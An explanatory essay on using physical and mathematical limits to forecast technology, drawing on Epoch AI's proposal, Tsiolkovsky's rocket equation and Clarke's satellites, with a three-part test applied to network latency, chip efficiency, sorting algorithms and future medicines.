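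Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought much harder about how capable AI systems might become than about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Forecasts about powerful AI often assume that enough good researchers could invent almost anything within a few years, but a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, and adding researchers does not help equally with both. The paper still finds it plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research.

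The essay proposes choosing a specific technology, stating how many AIs there are, how capable they are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. Epoch AI found only one public example, by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks. If a country's or a planet's energy supply doubled every month, the physical limit would matter almost at once, because the supply could grow 3,000-fold in a year, which is about the limit that Davidson and colleagues give for sunlight on Earth.

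Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is a successful early case. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, he showed that liquid fuels could make space travel possible. In his equation, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its fuelled weight to its empty weight. Escaping the Earth takes 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the time spent climbing. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 13 times as much full as empty. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at around 0.8 kilometres per second, the ratio would have to be more than a million.

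Tsiolkovsky's calculation was more useful than an upper limit because it identified a fuel that would work and showed why a familiar one would not. Clarke did something similar when he proposed three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay signals around the world. According to Epoch AI, he was about 19 years ahead. But neither man's physics gave a date, and both technologies needed decades of engineering and a great deal of government money.

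Epoch AI admits that it picked examples that worked out. To judge the method, someone would also have to collect examples that failed, such as detailed plans for machines that nobody ever built. It is still unclear whether Drexler's molecular machines will count as one of these failures.

Epoch AI's method also helps forecasters reason about minds they cannot imagine. If a billion AIs no better than top human experts could develop a technology in five years, a billion smarter ones with the same equipment presumably could too. But if human-level researchers would fail, smarter ones might still find a route that the others never would, so forecasters who find no route cannot conclude that the technology is out of reach.

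### A three-part test

Tsiolkovsky's calculation and the failures of the longer-range arguments suggest three conditions for a physical ceiling to support a forecast. The quantity must have a defined ceiling, the forecast must come near that ceiling, and somebody must know a route towards it. If only the first two hold, a forecaster can say that the quantity will not exceed the ceiling, but not that anyone will get close. If all three hold, the ceiling is also a reasonable guide to what people will build.

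The first condition is stricter than it sounds, because the choice of measure can create or remove a ceiling. Forethought gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its success rate can never exceed 100%, but the average time between its failures can grow without limit. Intelligence has no agreed unit. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

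| Forecast | Defined ceiling? | Does the forecast come near it? | Known route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay between London and New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operations per joule in 2045, for the present kind of chip | Yes, roughly | Yes | Mostly |
| Operations per joule in 2100, for any computer | Only for machines that erase bits | Perhaps | No |
| Efficiency of learning software | No | Unknown | Only up to the brain's level, and only in outline |
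| The medicines of 2045 | No | No | Only for particular medicines |

London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart. Light would take 37 milliseconds to make the round trip along the Earth's surface, or 36 through a straight tunnel. The fastest undersea cables take about 59, mainly because light travels about a third more slowly in glass. Engineers already make hollow fibres in which light travels at nearly full speed, so delays of around 40 milliseconds are a sensible forecast. A forecast of 30 milliseconds is wrong for any year, whatever kind of mind designs the network. Similarly, Clarke's satellites are nearly 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal relayed through one will always take at least 0.24 seconds.

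Limits on operations per joule help with only some forecasts. At the recent rate of improvement, the present kind of chip would reach Ho and colleagues' limit around 2044. That limit is calculated from the parts of a real chip, so anyone extending the trend to 2045 should expect it to slow by then unless a different technology takes over. At the same rate, computers would reach Davidson and colleagues' much higher limit, which is derived from Landauer's limit, in the 2080s. But nobody has a design that would get there, and reversible computers could exceed it. For 2100, this higher limit therefore rules out greater efficiency only for machines that erase bits.

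Some software does have a limit. Sorting a million items by comparing them two at a time takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison can at best halve the number of possible orders. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so no method can improve on it by more than about 3% on this measure. This limit comes from mathematics, but it passes the test just as the speed of light does. There is no comparable result for learning. The best evidence that learning software can improve is the brain, which shows that a certain level is possible but not what the highest level is. Forecasts of software progress therefore have to rely on measured trends and on judgments about how quickly the gains will shrink.

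A forecast of the medicines of 2045 has no quantity to which a physical limit could apply. Chemists often estimate that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible molecules small enough to be typical drugs. One molecule of each would weigh as much as 400,000 Suns, so nobody will test them all in a laboratory. But this again rules out only blind search. Physical limits do not show which molecules would slow Alzheimer's disease, or whether any would.

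A forecaster of such a drug would do better to start as Epoch AI suggests, with one disease and a definite standard of success. New drugs commonly take ten to fifteen years to develop, so a drug that doctors prescribe widely in 2045 will probably be in laboratories by the mid-2030s. The forecaster could count the candidates already in trials, look up how often similar ones have failed, and estimate how much better tools could speed up the trials. The forecast might still be badly wrong, but a more precise value for Landauer's limit would not improve it.
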